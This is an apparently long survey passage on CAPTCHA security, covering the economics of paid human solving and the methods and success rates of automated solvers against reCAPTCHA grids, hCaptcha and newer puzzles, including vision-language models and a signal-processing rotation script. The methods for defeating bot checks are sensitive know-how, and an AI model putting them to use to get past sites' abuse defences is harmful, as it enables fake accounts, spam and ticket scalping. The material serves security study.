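Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA makes abuse more expensive but does not stop it. A CAPTCHA works against an attacker who would earn less from a pass than the pass costs. Chellapilla and colleagues had already applied this economic reasoning to programs, and Motoyama's team extended it to hired people.

The argument fits in a short formula. Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the success rate and v the value of a pass to the attacker, after any other expenses. An attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each pass, so a pass costs c/p. The attack is profitable when

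c/p < v.

If a service charges $2 per 1,000 answers and 70% of them are correct and arrive in time, a useful answer costs $0.002/0.7, or about 0.29 cents. Some services charge only for correct answers, which brings the cost closer to the list price. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that CaptchaBot charged this way and claimed a success rate of at least 80%, which roughly agrees with the San Diego measurements.

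For an email account used for spam, the team cited an estimate that each message earned its sender about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 answers and 88% accuracy, an account costs about 0.11 cents and pays for itself after roughly 114 messages. If the provider closes it after 50 messages, v is only 0.05 cents and the spammer loses money. If the account survives for 1,000 messages, v is one cent and solving the CAPTCHA costs about a ninth of the revenue. The estimate came from a single study of spam sent in other ways. Messages from webmail accounts are more likely to arrive, so they may be worth more.

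Suppose a reseller makes $50 on each concert ticket and one CAPTCHA pass in 100 leads to a purchase. Each pass is then worth 50 cents. Even if answers cost $4 per 1,000 and only half are right, the reseller pays 0.8 cents per pass. The price would have to rise more than sixtyfold before the attack became unprofitable.

Resellers seem to buy such passes. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues report 1,632 requests aimed at event ticket sites in 2023, including more than 500 for Coldplay concerts and nearly 900 for the Rugby World Cup. The concert requests arrived as tickets went on sale.

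An attacker therefore breaks even at a success rate of c/v, which differs from site to site. If each attempt by a program costs $0.00001, that rate is 0.1% for the one-cent email account and 0.002% for the ticket.

It therefore makes sense for an operator to use a CAPTCHA first and more expensive checks later. Confirming a phone number by text message costs the site money and annoys visitors, so Motoyama and colleagues recommended saving such checks for the point at which an account would otherwise become profitable to an attacker. Google already asked for phone confirmation in some cases, such as when one network address opened several accounts. The researchers had heard that Gmail accounts, which used to sell for $8 per 1,000, had since become hard to buy at any price. If so, the CAPTCHA alone had not been enough, because paying people to solve it cost only $1 or $2 per 1,000 and left a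 seller most of the $8.

### How human prices limit software

Customers have little reason to pay more for a program's answers than for a person's, so the price of human solving limits what a program's owner can earn. Motoyama and colleagues imagined a service that could either spend $10,000 on a program with a 30% success rate or hire workers at $0.50 per 1,000 solved challenges. The program would have to solve 20 million challenges, in about 67 million attempts, before it cost less than the workers.

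Few programs would have lasted long enough to solve 20 million challenges. reCAPTCHA had changed its images by 24 January 2010, 40 days after news of Wilkins's solver appeared. Reaching 20 million in that time would have required half a million passes a day, when the researchers estimated that the whole industry could solve around a million a day. The owner they interviewed had tried software and called it "a big waste of time" because new solvers stopped working too quickly.

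Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums, went through the same cycle. In October 2008 its built-in solvers could read the standard CAPTCHAs of several popular forum packages. New versions of some of those packages soon defeated it, and in August 2009 Xrumer's developer added support for two human solving services. Its own solvers remained useful for CAPTCHAs that rarely changed, where they were usually perfectly accurate and took a second or less.

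By 2016 software could compete better with paid human solvers. For *I Am Robot*, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis sent 700 of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges to DeCaptcher, which still charged $2 per 1,000. Its workers passed 321, or 46% (the paper gives 44.3%), and took 22.5 seconds on average. The researchers' program, running on ordinary hardware without online services, passed 41.6% in 20.9 seconds at almost no cost per challenge.

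They also used what human solvers charged to estimate what automated passes were worth. Another of their programs could get at least 52,000 passes a day on reCAPTCHA's checkbox from a single network address, until Google changed the system in response to their report. At $2 per 1,000, those passes would have sold for about $104 a day. The estimate would have been lower if a human service had charged less, even with the same program.

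### Is human solving a break?

According to Baecher and colleagues, the reCAPTCHA developers' 5% rule does not count human solving as a break, whether an attacker hires workers or tricks visitors to another website into solving the challenges. This exclusion makes sense because a CAPTCHA is supposed to detect whether a person answered, and a paid worker is a person. Designers cannot fix this by making the challenge harder, because workers can pass any test that ordinary visitors can. Von Ahn and colleagues also hoped that a break would advance AI, which human solving does not do.

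For site operators, a CAPTCHA that no program can solve may still be fully bypassed by paid human solvers, because a fake account does the same damage whether a person or a program typed the letters.

In an April 2010 New York Times report, reprinted by Deccan Herald, Google engineering director Macduff Hughes said that the need to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs "proves that the tool is working". Von Ahn, one of reCAPTCHA's developers, said the cost should limit human solving to spammers who were already making money. Krebs on Security (2012) disagreed, calling CAPTCHAs ineffective against automated sign-ups and comment spam as long as people would solve them for pennies a day.

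Both views can be right about different sites. At $1 per 1,000, a CAPTCHA may protect a little-read blog from comment spam, but it adds almost nothing to the cost of reselling tickets. It also burdens honest visitors more than attackers. A visitor who values their time at $10 an hour and spends 20 seconds on a challenge loses about 5.6 cents' worth of time, while an attacker can buy the same answer for less than half a cent.

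For these reasons, human solving is a poor measure of how long a CAPTCHA scheme lasted. Workers could solve almost every scheme from the day it appeared, so most would have a lifespan of zero.

### Prices and workers since 2006

Wages fell quickly at first, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Some firms dropped out. SBL, an Indian outsourcing company, told the New York Times that it stopped solving CAPTCHAs because the work brought in only about $200 a month per employee.

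By January 2012 Antigate was advertising 1,000 answers for 70 cents to $1, and Kolotibablo told workers to expect 35 cents to $1. Both figures are the sellers' own, which Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) quotes from Krebs. Around 2021 the security company F5 tried working for another service, 2Captcha, and earned about 40 cents per 1,000 answers. F5 calculated that an eight-hour day at six seconds per challenge would earn $1.92.

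| Date | Customers paid per 1,000 | Workers earned per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | not available | about $10 | Symantec, as reported by Motoyama and colleagues |
| Mid-2008 | not available | $1.50 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| Mid-2009 | not available | $1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2010 | $1–20, commonly $2 | $0.50–1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2012 | $0.70–1 | $0.35–1 | Sellers' claims, in Boing Boing |
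| 2016 | $2, for pictures | not available | Sivakorn and colleagues |
| About 2021 | not available | $0.40 | F5 |
| 2023 | $1–4 | not available | Nguyen and colleagues |

Retail prices have changed little since 2010, even though the challenges have changed. At $1 per 1,000 challenges and 20 seconds per picture challenge, a solver would earn $1.44 in eight hours, before the service took its share. Farm labourers in many parts of India earned about $2 a day in 2010. The cheapest offers may therefore cover only quick challenges, or software may be solving some of the challenges.

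Newer CAPTCHAs have also changed the workers' job. In 2010 a service only had to forward a picture, but many websites now judge the visitor's behaviour as well. Nguyen and colleagues describe how the worker's software loads the challenge itself and returns a token, a short code that the website accepts as proof of a pass. The software needs the address of the website under attack to do this.

The researchers used this to study what customers were buying. They ran four worker accounts at 2Captcha and another service, 9kw, and altered each task so that the challenge would not load. Over 92 days in 2023, the accounts received 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 website addresses. About 60% were for Twitter, mostly to create accounts, and 84% involved puzzles from Arkose Labs. These figures include only requests passed on to workers, not any that the services solved with software.

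Evidence on prices since 2023 is thinner. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports a later field study in which a program built on a vision-language model worked on tasks through a 2Captcha worker account. One sample task showed a rate of 0.001, which would be $1 per 1,000 if the unit is dollars per challenge. *CAPTCHA Solver Services*, a guide from the CAPTCHA vendor GeeTest, lists both software and human workers among the methods solvers use, but does not estimate how much of the work each does. The 2Captcha experiment suggests that even the services may not always know, because a program can operate a worker's account.

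## reCAPTCHA's image grids

Google launched the checkbox version of reCAPTCHA in December 2014. When a visitor clicks "I'm not a robot", Google receives information about the browser, along with any cookie that links it to earlier use of Google's services, and uses this to calculate a risk score. If the score is good enough, a tick appears. Otherwise, the visitor has to solve a challenge.

Sivakorn and colleagues found that Google first mixed the new picture challenges with easy text ones, then made pictures the usual challenge over about six months. Google kept its hardest distorted text for visitors who had already solved several challenges or whose browsers failed certain checks. Programs could already read that text but people found it difficult, so the researchers suspected that Google was aiming it at paid workers rather than bots.

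The first picture challenges showed a sample photograph, usually with a word such as "wine", and the visitor picked the matching photographs from nine candidates. Later challenges name an object, most often something found on a street, and use one of two grids. One grid has nine separate photographs. In some versions, a new photograph replaces each one the visitor clicks, until none shows the object. The other grid is a single photograph cut into 16 squares.

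### Why the two grids are different vision problems

When the grid shows nine separate photographs, a program has to classify each one, for example by whether it contains a bus. Asirra set the same kind of task with cats and dogs. When the grid divides a single photograph into squares, the program has to locate the bus in the whole photograph and work out which squares it covers. The bus may fill five squares and touch the corner of a sixth, and a square that contains only a strip of red paint is hard to classify by itself.

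A visitor may have to guess whether Google counts a motorcycle's rider, a second motorcycle far in the background or a sliver of tyre as part of the right answer.

In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) gave 200 challenges of each kind to Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial vision-language model. It got 95.5% of the separate-photograph challenges exactly right but only 50.5% of the single-photograph ones. The larger number of squares, 16 instead of nine, explains little of the difference. The model's score on the separate photographs corresponds to about 99.5% accuracy on each one, and at that rate it would have got all 16 squares right about 92% of the time. Most of its mistakes on single photographs involved one to three squares at the edge of the object.

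### Matching tags to a word

The first published attack on the picture challenges, by Sivakorn and colleagues in 2016, used image recognition services that companies had built for other purposes. The program sent the sample picture and the nine candidates to a service that returned descriptive tags, such as "red wine", "bottle" and "dining" for a picture of a wine glass. It chose the candidates whose tags matched the word in the challenge. If the word was not among the tags, a small classifier trained on which tags usually go with which word picked the closest candidates. The program also searched the web for copies of each picture and, because Google often reused pictures, compared each one with 3,000 that the team had labelled by hand.

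The program passed 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges and took 19.2 seconds on average.

In 74% of challenges, only two of the nine pictures were correct, and Google accepted an answer that included both of them and one wrong picture. The program therefore always chose three pictures. On 700 stored challenges, the best recognition service picked exactly the correct pictures 40.2% of the time, but it would have passed 61.2% of the challenges under Google's more lenient rule.

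The rule also helped blind guessing. Three random picks out of nine include both correct pictures one time in 12. Allowing for the challenges with three correct pictures, a guessing program would have passed about 6% of the time, above the 5% threshold attributed to reCAPTCHA's developers.

The same attack passed 83.5% of 200 picture challenges from Facebook. Facebook's pictures were available at higher resolution, and its wrong answers had nothing in common with the right ones. reCAPTCHA, by contrast, often mixed pictures of wine with pictures of other food and drink, which made the tags less useful.

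After Sivakorn and colleagues reported their results, Google changed both the risk scoring and the picture challenges.

### Street scenes and object detectors

In *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021) tested recognition services on the newer pictures, giving each service 100 live challenges. Clarifai, the service behind the 2016 result, passed 27% of its challenges. Amazon's service did best at 47%, and Google's own passed 19%. A classifier the team trained on more than 98,000 pictures passed 21%.

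The new photographs showed ordinary streets. A square with a crosswalk might also contain a car and a traffic light, and the services often listed everything except the crosswalk. Objects also extended across several squares. Google's change therefore made the old approach much less effective, although it protected the grids only against programs that classified one square at a time.

Hossen and colleagues switched to an object detector, the kind of program Ousat and colleagues later used to find letters. It searches the whole picture and draws a box around each object it finds, and a short calculation then works out which squares each box covers. The team trained one detector on a public collection of everyday photographs and another on about 6,900 pictures of their own for objects the collection lacked, such as crosswalks and chimneys.

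This was practical because Google asked for few kinds of object. In 10,385 challenges the team collected from eight websites, there were only 19 kinds, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of the challenges.

The solver passed 656 of 788 live tests, or 83.25%, in an average of 19.93 seconds. This rate counts whole tests, which could contain several grids in a row, although about 81% of the passes took only one grid. The solver passed 84.7% of fixed grids and 71.3% of those that replaced each clicked picture.

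Two of Google's other defences made less difference. Website owners could choose between three security levels, and the solver passed 82% of 50 tests on the easiest, 78% on the middle one and 84% on the strictest. With samples that small, the differences mean little. Google had also added noise or distortion to some pictures, apparently to mislead recognition programs. At first the detectors found fewer than 60% of the objects in 52 badly affected pictures. After the team retrained them on pictures it had blurred and roughened, they found 73%.

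### What "100%" meant in 2024

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported that their solver could solve 100% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges. For grids of separate photographs, they trained a classifier on about 14,000 labelled pictures of 13 kinds of object. Its first choice was correct for 82.4% of test pictures. For grids made from a single photograph, they used a ready-made program that outlines objects. This program recognised nine of the 13 kinds, and the solver skipped challenges about the other four.

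The 100% figure is the share of sessions the solver passed when it could skip challenges and keep trying. In 100 runs on Google's demonstration page, the solver eventually passed every time, but it faced an average of 19.23 challenges per run and 91 in the longest. In other set-ups that risk scoring was less likely to flag, the average fell to 8.38 and then to 2.71. The exception to the 100% was one set-up in which the solver passed about 20 times, and then the service kept sending new challenges until the researchers stopped the next run at around 200.

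Plesner and colleagues compare their 100% with rates of 68% to 71% in earlier work, including 70.78% from 2016. The 2016 figure is the share of individual challenges solved. If the 2016 program had been allowed three independent tries per session and needed to pass only once, it would have succeeded in 97.5% of sessions. With unlimited tries, it would have come very close to 100%.

The researchers also compared their solver with a person. Under the conditions in which the solver averaged 2.71 challenges, the person averaged 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only one person took part, and Google mostly gave them grids with replacement pictures while giving the solver the other kinds. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people in general compare with the solver.

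Larger studies give a better idea of human performance, but they disagree. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a user study of reCAPTCHA, gives human accuracy on picture challenges as 93% and solving time as 10.4 seconds, while Searles and colleagues had measured 81% accuracy and longer times. If the higher accuracy figure is closer to ordinary use, people were still more accurate than the detectors of 2020.

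### Free models with no training for the task

Suphannee Sivakorn, who had led the 2016 attack, returned to reCAPTCHA with Samantha Gottlieb in September 2026. They wanted to know whether free models could solve the grids on an ordinary laptop without any training on CAPTCHAs. Halligan, an earlier solver, also needed no such training, but it used a cloud service that charged for each challenge.

For grids of separate photographs, the program uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures to score how well a picture fits a phrase. If the task is to find cars, the program scores each photograph against "a photo of cars" and "a photo of something else". It selects the photograph if the first phrase fits better by a set margin.

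For single photographs, the program uses OWLv2, which draws a box around anything in a picture that fits a phrase. The program then selects every square that the box covers by at least 10%. This can select the wrong squares because objects aren't rectangular. In one example, the box around a motorcycle also covered more than half of a square that showed only road.

The researchers collected 1,000 challenges from live websites, labelled them by hand and counted an answer as correct only if it included every right square and no wrong ones. CLIP solved 387 of the 662 challenges in which each square was a separate photograph, or 58%. OWLv2 solved 147 of the 338 in which a single photograph was divided into squares, or 43.5%, while CLIP solved only 12.7% of these. The researchers chose the models and settings using the same challenges, so the rates on new ones might be slightly lower.

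OWLv2's results also depended on the object. It solved 72.7% of the challenges about buses but none of the 24 about crosswalks, which are flat markings on the road.

The team then ran the two models together in 500 live sessions and allowed up to 20 challenges in each. The solver passed 463 sessions, or 92.6%. Successful sessions took a median of three challenges and 57 seconds.

Claude Sonnet 5 had been more accurate on both kinds of grid, but it was much less practical. On average, a separate-photograph challenge cost 15 cents and took 38 seconds, and a single-photograph one cost 27 cents and took 84 seconds. Human solving services charged $1 to $4 per 1,000 challenges in 2023. A reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb saw several live sessions run out of time. They did not report a live success rate for the model.

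### How 58% and 92.6% can both be right

The 58% figure is the chance of solving one separate-photograph challenge. The solver passed 92.6% of sessions, with up to 20 challenges per session. If tries are independent and one correct answer is enough, a program that solves 58% of challenges would pass 82% of sessions within two tries and 93% within three. At 43.5% per challenge, it would pass 94% within five.

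This calculation explains why the session rate is higher, but it doesn't fit the live results exactly. With 20 tries, even a program that solves 43.5% of challenges should fail only about one session in 90,000, yet the solver failed 37 of 500. The 500 sessions also took 2,931 challenges, almost six each, though the rates on stored challenges suggest about two would be enough. Google evidently did not always let the solver through after one correct answer, or the live challenges were harder. Some were certainly longer, since a grid with replacement pictures takes several correct rounds.

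Sivakorn and Gottlieb think the two rates also differ because Google marks answers more leniently than they did, for instance by accepting squares that show a motorcycle's rider. That may be true of individual challenges, but the solver still got only one session pass for every 6.3 live challenges, so other effects must have outweighed any leniency.

They attribute the failures mainly to risk scoring, which kept sending challenges to a visitor rated as suspicious, but also to the single photographs. Sessions with only separate-photograph challenges passed 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% when at least half of the challenges were single photographs. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because most failed sessions ran to 20 challenges and so had far more chances to include a single photograph than sessions that ended after one or two.

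### Why one number misleads for 2016 and 2026

The 70.78% of 2016, the 58% of 2026 and the 92.6% measure different things, so comparing them is misleading. Comparing the 2016 figure with the 58% would suggest that programs had become worse at reCAPTCHA's pictures, while comparing it with the 92.6% would suggest a large improvement.

| Solver | Pictures labelled for the task | What the figure counts | Sample | Success rate |
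|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakorn and colleagues | 3,000, plus 700 challenges | Live challenges, with some mistakes allowed | 2,235 | 70.78% |
| Hossen and colleagues | About 6,900 | Live sessions, mostly of one grid | 788 | 83.25% |
| Plesner and colleagues | About 14,000 | Live sessions, with tries until a pass | 50–100 per set-up | 100%, with one exception |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | None for training | Stored challenges, with no mistakes allowed | 662 and 338 | 58% and 43.5% |
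| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | None for training | Live sessions of up to 20 challenges | 500 | 92.6% |

The results are most comparable for exact answers on stored challenges with nine candidate pictures, where the rate rose from 40.2% in 2016 to 58% in 2026. The later task was harder in one respect, because the 2026 program had to decide how many pictures to select, while the 2016 program could always pick two and have the right number in most challenges. But Google had also replaced pictures of food with street scenes, so even these two figures come from different tests.

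In 2016, the best result against reCAPTCHA's image grids depended on online recognition services and thousands of hand-labelled pictures. Ten years later, an attacker needed only two free models and a laptop.

### Risk scoring and its fallback

The grids are still in use in 2026 partly because Google no longer relies on them alone, but also depends heavily on risk scores for visitors. In the 2024 experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the same recognition program needed about seven times as many challenges in one set-up as in another, mostly because Google judged the visitor differently.

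Risk scoring can also override a correct answer. When Hossen and colleagues ran their solver through a more common browser-automation tool, its success rate fell to 32%. The service rejected many answers that appeared to be right and refused 12 of 100 requests outright.

In October 2018 Google released reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no challenge. It gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1, and the website decides what to do with it. A low score is a sign of a bot, but a person with little browsing history can get one too. A site that blocked everyone with a low score would lose some real customers, so many sites give these visitors a picture challenge from the older version instead. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) adds that sites like the older version because it is easy to install and makes the check visible.

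The grid therefore gives people whom risk scoring has misjudged a second chance, but it gives bots one too. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call it the weakest link in the defence, because a program that fails the behavioural check goes straight to a puzzle it can probably solve. Their test is relevant because it used new browsers with no history and no Google account, which are the most likely to be shown a grid.

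The fallback still slows a program down. Their solver needed about 104 seconds per pass, including the time lost in failed sessions, so one laptop running all day would get roughly 830 passes, compared with the 52,000 or more that the checkbox attack of 2016 could collect. But an attacker can use more computers, and the only cost of running the models is electricity.

In 2014, when its own program could read reCAPTCHA's text, Google held that solving the puzzle did not defeat the service. The same reasoning applies to the grids, as long as risk scoring can stop a program that solves them. Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported their findings to Google on 6 September 2026, and their paper mentions no reply.

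Google could try altering the pictures again, but Salman and Bicakci found in simulations that a detector could regain much of its accuracy through retraining. Alterations cut a fast detector's accuracy from 83% to 0%. A vision-language model still recognised most of the altered pictures, and retraining the detector on that model's labels raised its accuracy to 65%.

Plesner thinks the protection depends largely on things other than the pictures. In July 2026 he told Live Science that many safety measures were "more tied to how you solve it" (Sun, 2026, *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*). Some newer services have dropped the puzzle.

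## hCaptcha and newer puzzles against vision-language models

hCaptcha, which the company Intuition Machines built as a drop-in replacement for reCAPTCHA, also began with picture grids, usually of nine photographs. Companies used the answers to label pictures for machine learning, and hCaptcha paid websites for each challenge their visitors solved. On 8 April 2020 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other sites, announced that it was switching from reCAPTCHA to hCaptcha because of privacy concerns and cost.

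### Nine categories from a public collection

Hossen and Hei began collecting hCaptcha challenges the following month. By July 2020 they had 5,000 from three websites, with only nine kinds of object as targets. All nine also appeared in OpenImages, a public collection of labelled photographs, so the researchers did not have to label any of hCaptcha's pictures. They used 45,000 OpenImages photographs to retrain a small network that could already recognise everyday objects. This took 143 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

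Their program passed 259 of 270 live challenges, or 95.93%, compared with the researchers' target of 50%. It took 18.76 seconds on average and needed only three processor cores and two gigabytes of memory.

The network was less accurate than this suggests. It named 88% of its test photographs correctly, so it would have got nine in a row right only about 32% of the time. But many of its mistakes were harmless, because confusing two categories has no effect when the challenge asks for a third. hCaptcha also accepted some incomplete answers. The researchers solved single grids by hand, deliberately leaving out one correct picture, and still passed 71.5% of the time.

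Because the categories were public, attackers did not have to label images themselves. Having to do so would not have stopped them for long, as Golle's attack on Asirra had shown. Less common categories would have helped only if hCaptcha had kept changing them.

hCaptcha also had little else to stop a program that recognised the pictures. The success rate stayed above 90% whether the program connected from a university, a commercial privacy service or the anonymity network Tor. hCaptcha tries not to show bots that it has detected them, so a pass on the screen might not have counted. To check, Hossen and Hei installed hCaptcha on a website of their own. Their program registered 369 fake accounts in 400 attempts on the moderate setting and 354 in 400 on the difficult one.

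What hCaptcha changed afterwards is less clear. By 2026 researchers listed it among services whose puzzles involve several steps or spatial reasoning, so it seems to have moved beyond simple grids. In a February 2026 blog post, hCaptcha (2026) said that most visitors to sites on its paid plans see no puzzle because it looks for abuse in the background. It still considered puzzles useful for slowing attacks and making them more expensive. hCaptcha sells the product it describes and based its account on its own attack data.

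### Puzzles that need more than a label

Other companies also moved to puzzles that a program could not solve just by naming objects. In a rotation puzzle, the visitor turns a circular piece of a picture until it lines up with the ring around it. In a sliding puzzle, the visitor drags a piece into a gap. In a counting puzzle, the visitor gives the total shown on several dice, and in a spatial puzzle, the visitor may have to move a figure to a given position or click icons in a set order. For *CAPTURE*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) collected 61,464 challenges of 25 types from 31 suppliers.

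Designers had several reasons to expect these puzzles to last. A solver had to combine recognition with counting, comparison or precise movement. Suppliers could also change the puzzle easily, while an attacker with a program trained on one type might have to start again. Puzzles that involve dragging also let the site check how the solver moves. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recorded slider movements at ten points and scored their smoothness, speed and duration.

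The second reason depended on attackers needing a new program for each puzzle. Vision-language models take images and text together and answer in text or actions. They weakened that reason because they can attempt a puzzle from its instructions alone.

### Halligan

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, which Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented in August 2025, describes Halligan, a solver that uses the vision-language model GPT-4o to turn each puzzle into a search problem. Halligan converts the picture and controls into an abstract description, then searches the possible answers for one that meets the goal. In a rotation puzzle, for example, the possible answers are angles, and the goal is to line up the two parts of the picture.

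Teoh and colleagues tested Halligan on 26 types of puzzle, with 100 challenges each. It solved 1,577 of the 2,600, or 60.7%, without training or worked examples for these puzzles. A supplier that switched between these types would therefore have gained much less time against Halligan than against the earlier trained solvers.

The 60.7% is an average over very different puzzles, using a model released in 2024. It shows that one program could handle many types by the summer of 2025, but it doesn't show how well the best models of 2026 do.

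### The benchmarks of 2026

Several research groups published new tests in 2026. By then, companies were offering AI agents that operate a web browser for a user, and a single CAPTCHA can stop such an agent partway through a task.

*CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) generated eight types of puzzle modelled on commercial ones, tested existing models on them and trained a small model of its own. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) used ten types and required each model to look at the page, click or drag, and submit an answer. *CAPTCHAARENA* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) built 20 types and gave people and programs the same 4,000 test puzzles through the same interface.

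| Benchmark | Published | Puzzle types | Best commercial model | Small model trained for the test | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | 8 | 47.4% | 82.9% | not available |
| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | 10 | 90.0% | none | not available |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 20 | 69.2% | 71.7% | 94.1% |

The scores for commercial models differ partly because the benchmarks covered different models. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. The 90.0% score is for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On the same puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 70.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 35.4%. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Claude Sonnet 4, but not Opus 4.6. None of the three benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so their scores are not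 an upper limit for current models.

The human figure of 94.1% comes from only two people. In *MCA-Bench*, people passed 74% of sliding puzzles and 76% of rotation puzzles, so ordinary visitors may do much worse than 94%.

An average can also hide puzzles that still work well. The model trained by Zhang and colleagues passed at least 90% of challenges on eight of the 20 types. Four types accounted for three-fifths of the gap between the model and people, so it trailed people by an average of about 70 percentage points on those four. A site that used only those four types would be much better protected against this model than the overall score suggests. As with audio alternatives, letting visitors swap one puzzle for another would undo that advantage.

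### The puzzles that remain hard

In the tests by Song and colleagues, the hardest task was clicking on icons in the right order. Opus 4.6 succeeded 55.5% of the time, and every other model less than 33%. Opus 4.6 passed only 63% of the puzzles that involve rearranging a board, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 88%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*, found that exact counting, precise geometry and actions in a fixed order remained difficult. Their system has a model write down every object in the picture, including the exact number, and draw a simple text diagram of how the objects relate before choosing an action. It then looks more closely at unclear areas and checks whether its answer still holds when the picture is shifted or recoloured. Published in October 2026, it raised success rates by 21.3 to 25.8 percentage points over an ordinary browser agent using the same models.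 (The model trained by Zhang and colleagues is also called CaptchaAgent, but the two are unrelated.)

A CAPTCHA may count as broken even if it looks hard in a benchmark. GPT-5.4 passed only 25.25% of the icon-order challenges, but that is about five times the 5% threshold attributed to reCAPTCHA's developers. If a site allowed three independent attempts, the model would get through about 58% of the time.

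Live sites may be harder than these tests. Opus 4.6 scored 90.0% on clean pages that checked only the final answer. Song and colleagues report that success rates fell when they surrounded the puzzle with distracting content, and fell further when the page also required a believable sequence of clicks and drags.

Companies that sell behavioural checks publish comparisons too, but their results need independent confirmation. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five systems that show no puzzle, including Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human. It reports significant differences between them, but Roundtable designed the test and benefits if its product does well.

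A widely reported example from September 2026 also suggests that strong models can still fail. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of a transcript that Anthropic released in a report on security incidents. One of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models, which is not generally available, had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same pictures repeatedly without settling on an answer until the challenge expired. It also had trouble working out that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

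This is good evidence that a powerful model can fail a simple-looking puzzle, and that a time limit can matter as much as accuracy, but a single transcript can't show how often that happens. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, and he wrote, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." Even if confirmed, those reports would be little evidence of how often the model succeeds on real websites.

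### A script that beat the models

*Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026), from Bern University of Applied Sciences, provides the clearest evidence that a puzzle can be hard for a general model but easy for another program. Its puzzles come from sites on the darknet, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymity software. Many visitors to these sites turn off JavaScript, the language that web pages use to run programs in the browser, because sites can use it to track them. Without JavaScript, a site can't observe mouse movements or the timing of clicks (Help Net Security, *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*), so it has to rely more on the puzzle itself to tell people from programs.

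The rotation puzzle had eight possible answers, 45 degrees apart. The researchers wrote a short script that finds the angle at which the edge of the inner picture best matches the edge of the ring around it. The script uses standard signal processing and needs no training.

| Solver | Correct out of 10 | Average time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 10 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.3 |
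| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 1 | 65.9 |

Random guessing would get about one in eight right, so GPT-4o and Grok did no better than chance. Fehrensen and Hubler used GPT-4o, an old model, because OpenAI's newer ones lacked a setting they needed to make runs repeatable.

The test used only ten puzzles, so the difference in accuracy between the script and Gemini could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%, and the script's true rate could be as low as 69%. The script was more than 11,000 times faster, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

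The models seemed to recognise what was in the pictures but had trouble working out the angle. When the researchers showed them all eight rotated versions and asked which looked right, GPT-4o's score rose from one to five, Grok's without reasoning from one to seven, and Gemini's from seven to eight. When they let the models call the script, GPT-4o and Grok got all ten right. Gemini got only eight because it sometimes replaced the script's correct answer with a wrong one. Some of the original puzzles didn't line up exactly at any of the eight allowed angles, so the right answer looked slightly wrong.

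The results were similar for a puzzle that asks visitors to click the one circle with a gap. Another script solved all ten puzzles in 1.4 seconds each. Gemini also solved all ten but took 44 to 88 seconds, while GPT-4o solved two and Grok solved one.

The models did better on the third puzzle, which asked visitors to pick out insects in photographs, drawings and pixel art. Gemini got all ten right. The researchers did not try a script on this puzzle, because matching edges does not help a program recognise a dragonfly. An attacker can choose between a script and a model depending on the puzzle.

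### General failure and purpose-built solvers

A test of a general model shows only what an attacker can do with almost no preparation. Most earlier CAPTCHAs were broken by programs written or trained for one kind of puzzle, and the results from Wang and colleagues show how large the difference between the two approaches can be. All the figures in this table are success rates on the same generated puzzles.

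| Puzzle | Six commercial models | Halligan | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a picture | 3.5–50% | 36% | 86% |
| Sliding a piece into place | 3–44% | 41.5% | 91.5% |
| Finding connected icons | 7.5–47.5% | 34% | 71% |
| Selecting images | 32.5–52% | 66% | 71% |
| Clicking in order | 0–72.5% | 71% | 87.5% |
| Counting dice | 42–75.5% | 43% | 72.5% |
| Counting darts | 37–88.5% | 69.5% | 93% |
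| Matching coordinates | 35.5–93.5% | 76.5% | 91% |

The trained model has seven billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), which is small by current standards. It first copied correct solutions, then practised on new puzzles and received a reward for solving them. On the harder types, it was also rewarded for marking the relevant parts of the picture before acting. This second reward helped with a common cause of failure, which was missing relevant areas. The model passed 16% of the time when it marked fewer than 20% of the relevant areas, compared with 91% when it marked more than 60%.

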